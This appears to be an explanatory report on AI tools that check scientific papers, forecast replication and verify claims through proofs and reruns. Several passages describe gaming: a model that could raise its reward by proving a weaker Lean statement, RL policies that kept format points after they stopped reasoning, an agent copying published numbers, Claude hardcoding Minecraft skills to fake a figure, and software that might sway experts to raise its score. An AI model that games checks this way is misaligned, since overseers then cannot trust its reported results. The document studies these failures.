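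Acknowledged errors are scarce, so other researchers insert errors themselves. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had two language models list the main claims of recent machine-learning papers and then alter the text to undermine one claim at a time. The model that wrote each error then searched the altered paper for it, and the researchers discarded any error it found. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed all the filters and resulted in a usable paper. The final set has 713 papers with one inserted error each.

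GPT-5 located 39.1% of the planted errors in FLAWS when it could name up to ten passages, and 9.0% when only its top choice counted. It named about 8.5 passages per paper, so a human reader would have to examine about 22 passages for every planted error found. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes that were already in the paper. Recall is low partly because the filters removed errors that a model caught easily. GPT-5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted but only 31% of its own, which it had already missed once when the benchmark was built. FLAWS is therefore useful for comparing models and studying what they overlook, but not for estimating what share of ordinary errors they would catch.

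Google's Paper Assistant Tool did far better on real errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on the 26 SPOT papers from mathematics and computer science that contain faulty equations or proofs. These papers have 29 such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single pass, and the full tool, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and has separate agents examine each segment with access to the whole paper. Another agent merges their reports and uses web search to catch invented references. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single pass accepted a false statement, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

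The single pass was tested on only 29 errors, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The rise from o3's 21.1% to 55.2% doesn't measure a year's progress, because the older figure covers every type of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader, as Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge.

A newer model's training data might also include text about the retractions, but there is some evidence that this matters little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, all withdrawn well before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models recognized only 12 to 18% as retracted, and their explanations for these were usually wrong.

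Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided the problem by using papers newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model in their test. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. Some models received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received 978 lines of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the results were:

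| Model | Errors found with the short prompt | Errors found with the long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found over half of the errors in Google's study, found 2.4% of the planted mathematical errors with the short prompt and 45.2% with the long one. Recall therefore depends heavily on the prompt and the kind of error, and a figure from one study may not hold in another. Recall also depends on the field; with the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors in the machine-learning papers.

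Errors in which an astrophysics paper misreported a cited source were especially hard to catch. Most systems found no more than 27% of them. The researchers' system, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature.

Some errors are omissions, which leave no false statement to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether unfavorable results had been left out, but no system did.

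Length itself makes papers harder to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 human- and AI-written criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the systems lost track of material spread over long papers and their supplements, didn't know a subfield's conventions, or exaggerated minor issues.

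Planted errors can be invalid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inspected 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A model that correctly ignores an invalid error still loses recall, so very high scores on such tests may be impossible.

### Raising no false alarms

The Google study reported a recall of 89.7% on the SPOT errors but did not report precision, so readers can't tell how many of the tool's flags were false alarms. A program that flags every sentence of every paper has a recall of 100% but is useless, so recall alone is not enough to show that the tool is fit to serve as a verifier.

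Some models come close to flagging everything. Thelwall asked the same three open models whether articles from eight MDPI journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure of. The models reported errors in between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. The model mattered more than the journal. In *Humanities*, GPT-OSS 120B reported errors in 58% of the articles and Gemma 3 27B in 97%. Thelwall then checked some of the alleged errors in 30 articles. Some were not errors, others were trivial (a missing decimal point, for example), and only two were plausible and possibly serious. Gemma 3 would presumably report errors in almost any flawed paper too, which would give it nearly perfect recall but no ability to tell flawed papers from sound ones.

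A checker that flags almost every paper can still be right about most of its flags. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 lists possible mistakes and then reviews the list to remove false alarms. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers themselves examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker's recall on 90 planted errors was 60.0%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, and the checker flagged potentially serious ones in 24 to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Nearly every paper seems to contain a real mistake. A verifier that rejected papers for any mistake would reject almost all of them, so it also has to judge whether a mistake affects the claim being checked.

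This also casts doubt on o3's 6.1% precision on SPOT. Son and colleagues counted every flag not on their list of errors as false, because their case studies suggested that other real errors were very unlikely. If ordinary papers each contain several small mistakes, some of those flags were probably correct.

Higher precision tends to come with lower recall, much as strict prompts reduce one kind of error but increase another. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their scientists' ratings, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of 26.6%. In the psychology test, systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct.

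Running a model repeatedly makes the trade-off worse. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time. Ten runs produce about 100 issues, which someone has to sift through to find one real error. Their tool merges and checks its reports to limit this. Authors tried an earlier version on papers they were about to submit to two conferences. About nine in ten respondents found it helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

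Zubeldia and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence on false alarms. They also ran their systems on unaltered copies of the same papers, and most had a false-positive rate below 10%. Flags about mathematics were the main source of false positives. Some systems can therefore find well over half of the planted errors without objecting to everything. But the test is small and relied largely on language models to decide which objections were valid. For mathematical objections, it used a module of Skepthical, one of the systems being tested.

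A false-positive rate of 10% can be too high when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 10 claims in 1,000 are false, it raises 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 7%. Similarly, a verdict of "supported" is unreliable when few claims are true.

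## Judging claims before the evidence exists

A verifier cannot settle an untested claim by reading carefully. The claim may concern a battery that no laboratory has built, or a published finding that no other team has tried to repeat. The verifier can only forecast what the evidence will show, so a probability is a better answer than "supported" or "refuted".

### Which published findings hold up

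In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) to forecast which findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up. According to DARPA's *SCORE*, the agency did this because the Department of Defense bases some of its plans and investments on such research, and many published results had failed when other scientists repeated the work. The program was supposed to produce software that gives each claim a confidence score at least as reliable as those from the best human methods.

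Testing such software requires knowing which findings hold up, so DARPA also paid for replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports the program's attempts to replicate 274 claims, 55% of which succeeded. Some papers contributed several claims, and counted by paper, the success rate was 49% across 164 papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The failures are not mainly due to small samples, because the typical replication was large enough to detect an effect of the original size more than 99% of the time.

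The success rate also depends on what counts as success. The 49% figure requires a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Across the 13 measures the researchers tried, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. A forecaster trained on one of these measures learns to predict that measure, which is only a stand-in for whether the claim is true.

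Human forecasters did fairly well, with success rates of 76% for structured group discussion and 78% for betting markets, according to Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). None of the three automated systems was consistently effective. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, their developers designed them to predict experts' assessments. The systems matched the general spread of the experts' scores modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times (2026) that the software was picking up some signal but would have to be much more accurate before anyone could use it alone.

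### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives a claim an 80% chance of being true can't be marked simply right or wrong. Such forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false.

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. The table shows the average score for several reported probabilities when the forecaster believes the claim has a 70% chance of being true.

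| Stated probability | Cost if true | Cost if false | Average cost at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest answer costs least, and this holds for any claim. If the real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the average penalty in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on that score would learn to assign a probability of 1 to anything it estimated as more likely than not. A developer who wants honest probabilities from an AI, as the nonprofit LawZero does from its planned Predictor, needs a score without this flaw.

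A low Brier score requires both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 prove true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all findings replicate, a forecaster that always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which findings are more likely to replicate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the claims that prove true from those that don't.

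The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated the SCORE replications, has used the Brier score in a public forecasting contest since 2025. Teams received the results of past replications and then estimated the probability that each new claim would replicate. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* lets readers compare all three rounds. The last column shows how much more often findings replicated in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts than in the bottom fifth.

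| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams scoring better than 0.25 | Top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

A score of 0.25 is easy to reach, since a forecaster gets it by predicting 0.5 every time. In the second round, a forecaster who knew only the overall replication rate could have predicted 0.55 every time and scored 0.2475. The same prediction would have scored 0.2565 in the third round, worse than 0.25, because a smaller share of findings replicated. This fits the organizers' suggestion that some teams had grown used to the earlier, higher rate. The third round also had few claims and moved from social science to health behavior. The comparison slightly overstates the teams' performance, because each team's result comes from its best set of predictions.

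Still, a 45-point gap between the top and bottom forecasts shows that they do distinguish between claims to some degree. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organizers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they would consider automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every claim either a 72% or a 28% chance would score about 0.20, so the target requires roughly 72% accuracy, slightly less than the human forecasters in SCORE achieved.

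*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) combined human and software forecasts in a prediction market, where traders buy contracts on whether a finding will replicate and the price serves as the probability. Each software trader represented one of 402 past replications. It bought contracts when a new paper resembled the old one in features such as its statistics and authors, and it bet only on the outcome that the old finding had. The human traders could read the paper and had $25 to invest in each market. The mixed markets matched or beat software-only markets in all of the six fields except marketing and education. However, each field had only five findings, so one lucky forecast could change the ranking.

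### Backtesting

Nobody had yet published the replication results that those traders were betting on, so nobody could look up the answers. Such results are scarce because replications are slow and expensive. Backtesting gets around the wait by treating a recent result as if it were still in the future. The method has five steps, as used by Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025), in *MATTER-OF-FACT*, a test set of claims about materials science:

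1. Choose a recent paper. One from 2022 showed that heat treatment can reduce the retained austenite, a soft crystal form of iron, in a certain stainless steel to less than 5%.
2. Have a language model write a true claim and a false claim about the paper's results. One false claim was that no heat treatment could bring the austenite below 15%.
3. Fix the date on which the paper appeared, and let the verifier search only earlier work.
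4. Ask the verifier whether each claim is feasible.
5. Compare its answers with what the paper reported.

The full set has 8,400 claims from 500 papers, half of them true. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025, got 72% right, where guessing would get 50%. Current models may do better. OpenAI's o4-mini got 71% right, but 96% when the researchers gave it the source paper, so the missing evidence was its main problem. Searching earlier papers made little difference. Letting the models write and run simulations lowered their scores, although the researchers kept these runs very short to save money. Every model did worse on claims with specific numbers than on qualitative ones.

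Part of the 72% may come from the wording of the claims, because a language model wrote the false ones and may have given them a recognizable style. The usual check for such giveaways is to hide the evidence, but that doesn't work here because the task is already to judge claims without direct evidence. Giving o4-mini twenty solved examples raised its score from 58% to 71%. The model may have learned what counts as feasible, or only what the invented claims look like.

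A forecaster this weak can still save a laboratory money. With access to earlier papers, o4-mini accepted 60% of the true claims and rejected 82% of the false ones. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 would work. At those rates, the model would accept 6 of the good ideas and about 178 of the bad ones, so the laboratory would run about 184 experiments instead of 1,000 and still make 6 of the 10 discoveries. Jansen and colleagues arrive at a similar estimate. But the model would be far too unreliable to settle which ideas work, because only about 3% of the ideas it accepted would work.

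Backtesting also treats the new paper as the truth, so its labels show only whether that paper supports a claim. Training on these labels teaches a model to predict what papers will report, including their mistakes. Papers also tend to omit dead ends, which makes published claims tidier than the ideas scientists try out day to day. A model that does well on published claims may do worse on those rougher ideas.

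### When the model already knows the answer

The date limit in a backtest restricts which papers the verifier can look up, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training. If the training data included the source paper, the model may be recalling the answer rather than forecasting it, a problem researchers call leakage.

Jansen and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing each model's accuracy on papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff. A model that was remembering answers should do better on the older papers.

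| Model | Papers before the cutoff | Papers after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.2% | 66.1% |

The differences are about one percentage point and go both ways, which is good evidence that these three models were not relying on memory. It is weak evidence about other models, since a larger one may have memorized more of its training data. Jansen and colleagues advise anyone who uses the test set to repeat the comparison for each new model. The comparison could also miss leakage if the newer claims were easier, because that would offset the drop in accuracy when a model can't rely on memory.

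Using only papers published after the model's training cutoff reduces the risk of leakage, but this protection weakens as developers train new models on more recent text. In reinforcement learning, leakage also affects what the model learns, because a policy that has memorized the outcome earns the full reward without forecasting anything. Training may then strengthen its recall without improving its judgment about new experiments.

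### Claims about what is technically possible

Governments also want to judge claims about technology they cannot inspect, such as a rival's announcement that it can break encryption with a quantum computer. DARPA's program for this is SciFy, short for Scientific Feasibility. DARPA's *SciFy* describes a plan to split each claim into parts that software can verify using published research, scientific principles, data and simulations. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of armor that repairs itself. The armor would have to stay solid in the tropics and the Arctic, so the claim fails if the literature or a simulation indicates that the material melts on a hot day.

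This approach is better at rejecting claims than confirming them. A claim fails if any part of it is impossible, but parts that each work alone may not work together. DARPA therefore expects the software to also assess the whole system, including whether its parts are compatible.

The program has three tests, or sprints, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. In the first, each team had 48 hours to assess a set of claims with its software, and the evaluators compared the results with human experts' analyses. One claim was that additives containing fluorine let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 volts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal.

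*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) contains the 197 claims from this sprint. Materials scientists wrote the claims from scratch, so a language model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The scientists also rated the feasibility of each claim from −2 to 2. A claim counts as feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using current knowledge and technology. Because knowledge and technology can change, anyone using the claims has to restrict the software to what was known on the date of the ratings.

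One of the benchmark's measures of agreement is weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If DARPA was using this measure and its customary labels, "moderate" means between 0.41 and 0.60. The scores measure agreement with expert opinion rather than with experimental results, so software that correctly disagreed with an expert would lose points.

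Such disagreements may have happened. Clayton Kerce, a member of one of the teams, told Scientific American that the AI analysis led the experts to change their assessment 19 percent of the time. He was recalling the figure from memory, and DARPA was still compiling the official numbers.

The 19% figure alone doesn't show whether the experts' judgments became more accurate. If they were initially right about 80 of 100 claims, changing 19 judgments could leave them right about as many as 99 or as few as 61. Kerce attributes the changes to the software's ability to connect findings across far more literature than a person can keep in mind, which would be genuine insight. But a long, confident analysis can also sway an expert when it is wrong. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026), a study partly funded by SciFy, cautions that language models may give confident explanations with no basis in the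 evidence.

Experimental results would show whether the experts' revised ratings were improvements. Without those results, the evaluators could mix some deliberately wrong analyses with the real ones and count how often the experts changed their ratings to agree with the wrong ones. They should also score the software against the experts' original ratings. If they used the revised ratings, the software could raise its score by persuading the experts, even when it was wrong.

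When Scientific American published its account in May 2026, DARPA was still evaluating the AI sprint, and the quantum computing sprint had not started.

### Learning to predict results

Predicting the exact result of an experiment is harder than judging whether a claim is plausible. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 31, 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the scientists measured, then asks for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short text. The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The best models beat the experts, but neither were accurate enough for a laboratory to rely on.

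The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could rely on the experts' predictions for the results they rated most predictable and run experiments for the rest, but the models' ratings would not help it choose which experiments to run.

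Models also had trouble working out which background facts mattered. Facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but facts the models generated themselves often lowered it.

Training can greatly improve prediction on a narrow task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas collected from public rankings of AI methods for language tasks. A model reads a research goal and two methods, without their results, and predicts which scored higher. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.1% of the test pairs right before training and 77.1% after training on about 10,600 labeled pairs. The much larger GPT-5, without this training, got 61.1%.

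The researchers showed the model each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would get 25% of the pairs right, and one that always chose the first idea would get none. A model that guessed once and kept the same choice when the order changed would get 50%. The untrained model scored 20.1%, below the 25% expected from separate guesses, because the order affected its choices. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning to ignore the order, which takes no insight into research.

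The trained model's skill carried over only partly to new material. On newer rankings from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Both models did worse than on the main test, but GPT-5 dropped 15 points and the trained model dropped 31. One likely reason is that the main test used the same rankings and years as the training data. The model could learn from the training pairs which kinds of methods had done well on a ranking and use that on the test pairs, whereas a real forecaster would not yet have those results. On a collection built by another team, the best version of the trained model scored 67.5%, so at least some of its skill was more general.

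The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, hoping the model would explain its choices. A correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and the model could gain or lose up to 1 point for its format. One version stopped reasoning partway through training but still received the format points. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Another version gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even when neither description had a date. Two versions that were first trained on examples of written reasoning kept producing coherent explanations, and one scored 71.4%. But because the reward didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, even a coherent explanation may not be the reason for the model's choice.

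Forecasts can improve once an experiment has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of each of 682 real language-model training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it is perfect. On smooth curves, which show a model's error falling over time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66. The best program that only extrapolates the curve scored 0.62, so understanding the experiment added little. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, while the best extrapolation program in the main comparison scored 0.13.

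The clearest sign of real understanding comes from a smaller experiment with 36 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair differed by a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both predicted the better run in every pair. Picking whichever run was ahead when the visible part ended would have been right in 46% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on public records of past runs, and it matched the best language model on the smooth curves but not on the reward curves.

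These forecasts could help a developer decide which runs to continue, but no method reliably predicted which runs would eventually fail. A developer who needed to know whether a run would fail would have to let it continue.

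## Checking by rerunning, computing and proving

A verifier can sometimes produce evidence itself instead of forecasting a result. Depending on the claim, it can check a formal proof, do a calculation, rerun the original code, or rebuild the experiment from the paper's description. Checking a formal proof is the most conclusive of these methods, and rebuilding an experiment is the least, because someone still has to judge whether the experiment was rebuilt correctly.

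### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug of the kind that can make Lean accept a false theorem. But the post is mainly about the risk that the theorem in the Lean code may not be the theorem in the paper.

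Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward translation into Lean states this for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The translation is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass.

Mistakes that make a statement false therefore show up when nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof passes and looks like a success. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's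 corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

The same month, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the Lean proof. They compared its definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal argument with the version in ordinary language. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the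 earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers do not test for.

Reading a formal statement can take a long time. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof passes, since a garbled definition would probably have made the theorem false. But the proof could also pass if a mistake in the definitions made the theorem easier to prove.

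In training, a developer can avoid much of this trouble by having people decide in advance which statement the model must prove. A model that could choose its own statement might raise its reward by proving a weaker one.

The amount of computing needed varies widely. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the post's author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. Finding a proof can still take far more computing than checking it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes an 88-hour search by 10,000 AI agents for a proof about the equations of fluid flow.

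### Calculation

A program can answer many questions in physics and chemistry by computing from known equations. Suppose a particle's spin has an amplitude of 0.6 for "up" and 0.8 for "down" along the vertical axis. The chance of measuring "up" along that axis is 0.6², or 36%. Along one horizontal axis, it is ((0.6 + 0.8)/√2)², or 98%. A solver will get both numbers right every time, but something else has to work out from the question which axis is meant. If it picks the wrong axis, the final answer will be wrong even though the solver's calculation is correct.

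Qu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *QuantumQA*, address this by pairing solvers with a model that checks meaning. They used both to verify a large set of quantum mechanics questions, and then to reward a model trained on those questions. Programs calculate one part of the reward, a reward model scores several aspects of the response's meaning, and a rule adjusts the balance between the two. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, did better than the baselines and was competitive with proprietary models.

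Averaging the solver's score with a score for meaning can reward wrong answers on hard questions. Suppose the reward is a plain average of the solver's score, which is 1 or 0, and a meaning score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with a polished explanation might get (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, and a correct answer with a poor explanation (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, so the correct answer would still score higher. But on a hard question, all eight answers in a GRPO group may be wrong. The solver then gives every answer zero, only the meaning score separates them, and training would reward whichever wrong answer had the highest meaning score. A rule could ignore the meaning score whenever the number is wrong, but then the policy would learn nothing from questions where every answer in the group is wrong.

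### Rerunning the authors' code

Most papers report what happened when the authors analysed some data, not a result that follows from known equations. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish replication, which uses new data, from reproduction, which uses the original data. Reproduction can mean rerunning the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, or trying other reasonable ways to analyse the data.

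Even rerunning code used to be hard. In a 2022 challenge for machine-learning papers, experts failed to reproduce over a third of the papers even though they had the code and data, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons: software the authors forgot to mention, mismatched versions, different operating systems and randomness in the analysis.

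AI agents can now do most of this work. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton, asks an agent to get a paper's code running and obtain its results. *CORE-Bench Hard*, a page by the benchmark's makers, declares it solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's coding software than with the benchmark's. Part of the improvement came from correcting by hand cases that the verifier had wrongly graded as failures.

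An agent that has the original paper can also copy the published number without running anything. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a follow-up to CORE-Bench, therefore instructs the agent to reproduce each result only by running the original paper's code. A verifier has to look at what the agent ran to check that it followed this instruction, because comparing the final numbers can't show whether the agent copied them.

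A successful rerun shows that the published code and data produce the published result, but it repeats any bug in the code. Redoing the calculations in the arsenic paper would not have shown whether the original samples were contaminated.

Reruns can also test individual claims. *VERITAS* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a paper's claims, runs its method, repairs whatever breaks, and checks each claim against the results. In tests on 65 papers from computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics, it beat two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on every measure. The tool returns a score weighted by each claim's importance, the repaired code, and a list of all the repairs, each rated by how serious it was.

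The list matters because a repair can change the result. If an agent replaces a missing dataset with a similar one, a mismatch no longer counts against the paper, and a match supports it less strongly. The overall score can also hide the failure of a central claim. For example, if a paper has one central claim with a weight of 5 and five minor claims with a weight of 1 each, it still scores 50% when only the central claim fails. A developer who wants to reward true claims should use the verdicts on individual claims instead.

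Many claims are hard to turn into a test. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, a library that expresses a claim as a relation a program can check. For example, "method A beats method B on every dataset" becomes a comparison that must hold for each dataset. By default the program checks the relation against the results already reported, though an agent can also run new experiments with the released code. Only 55 of 243 claims got a formal version that reviewers judged faithful to the original. ARATest reached a verdict on 40 claims, of which 32 held and 8 contradicted the evidence linked to them. Finding those contradictions is useful, but a reward based on the library would give no signal for about five claims in six.

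Repeated runs can disagree as well. An unrelated tool for medical images, also called VERITAS, writes and runs its own statistical tests of a hypothesis. *VERITAS* (2026) reports the results of running it 100 times on each of two hypotheses. For a simple comparison of heart function between groups, every verdict was right. For a survival analysis of brain tumor patients that had to adjust for other factors, only 68 runs finished, and verdict accuracy was 37.7%. The correct verdict was still the most common, so taking the most frequent answer from many runs would have worked here, but a single run would have been a poor basis for a reward.

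Tests of such tools may also overstate their accuracy. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks consist entirely of papers whose results can be reproduced or replicated. A tool that approved every paper would make no mistakes on these benchmarks.

### Rebuilding the work from the paper

An agent that writes its own code from the paper's description avoids bugs in the original code but can add its own. Kohler and colleagues had agents redo the analyses of social-science papers this way. The agents received the original data and a description of each paper's methods, but they could not see the paper, its results or its code, so they had no published number to copy. When a new estimate doesn't match the published one, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake, the description left out a step, or the original analysis was wrong.

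Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used this kind of work as a training reward. They built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. They trained an agent called Faraday on the 242 tasks from machine-learning papers; the other 68 come from papers that apply AI to other sciences. They call the work replication, but it is entirely computational.

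Each task hides one results figure from a paper. The agent receives the rest of the paper, internet access, a seventh of a powerful graphics processor and 60 minutes to produce the figure by running experiments. Few of the original experiments can run in an hour on this hardware, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that tests the same idea. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and can hand the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on a far larger model.

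No program can decide whether a scaled-down experiment is a fair one, so the reward comes from a grader with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure, which keeps the criteria on the paper's claims and away from details such as axis ranges. The rubric has five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the work supports the paper's claim
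- whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it acted with integrity, following its instructions and not cheating.

The grader is Codex running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to examine the hidden figure, the agent's code and a full record of the agent's actions, and it can rerun the code. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward. During training, the researchers averaged three gradings of each attempt to reduce noise. The grader also estimated how much each of the agent's steps had contributed, so that useful steps got more of the credit than in basic GRPO.

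Access to the code matters because a faked figure can look right. One figure in the set shows that an AI playing *Minecraft* can reuse skills it learned earlier. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills into the program by hand, so its player didn't learn or reuse any. Faraday had its player learn the skills and then apply them to new tasks. A grader that saw only the two figures could easily have missed the difference.

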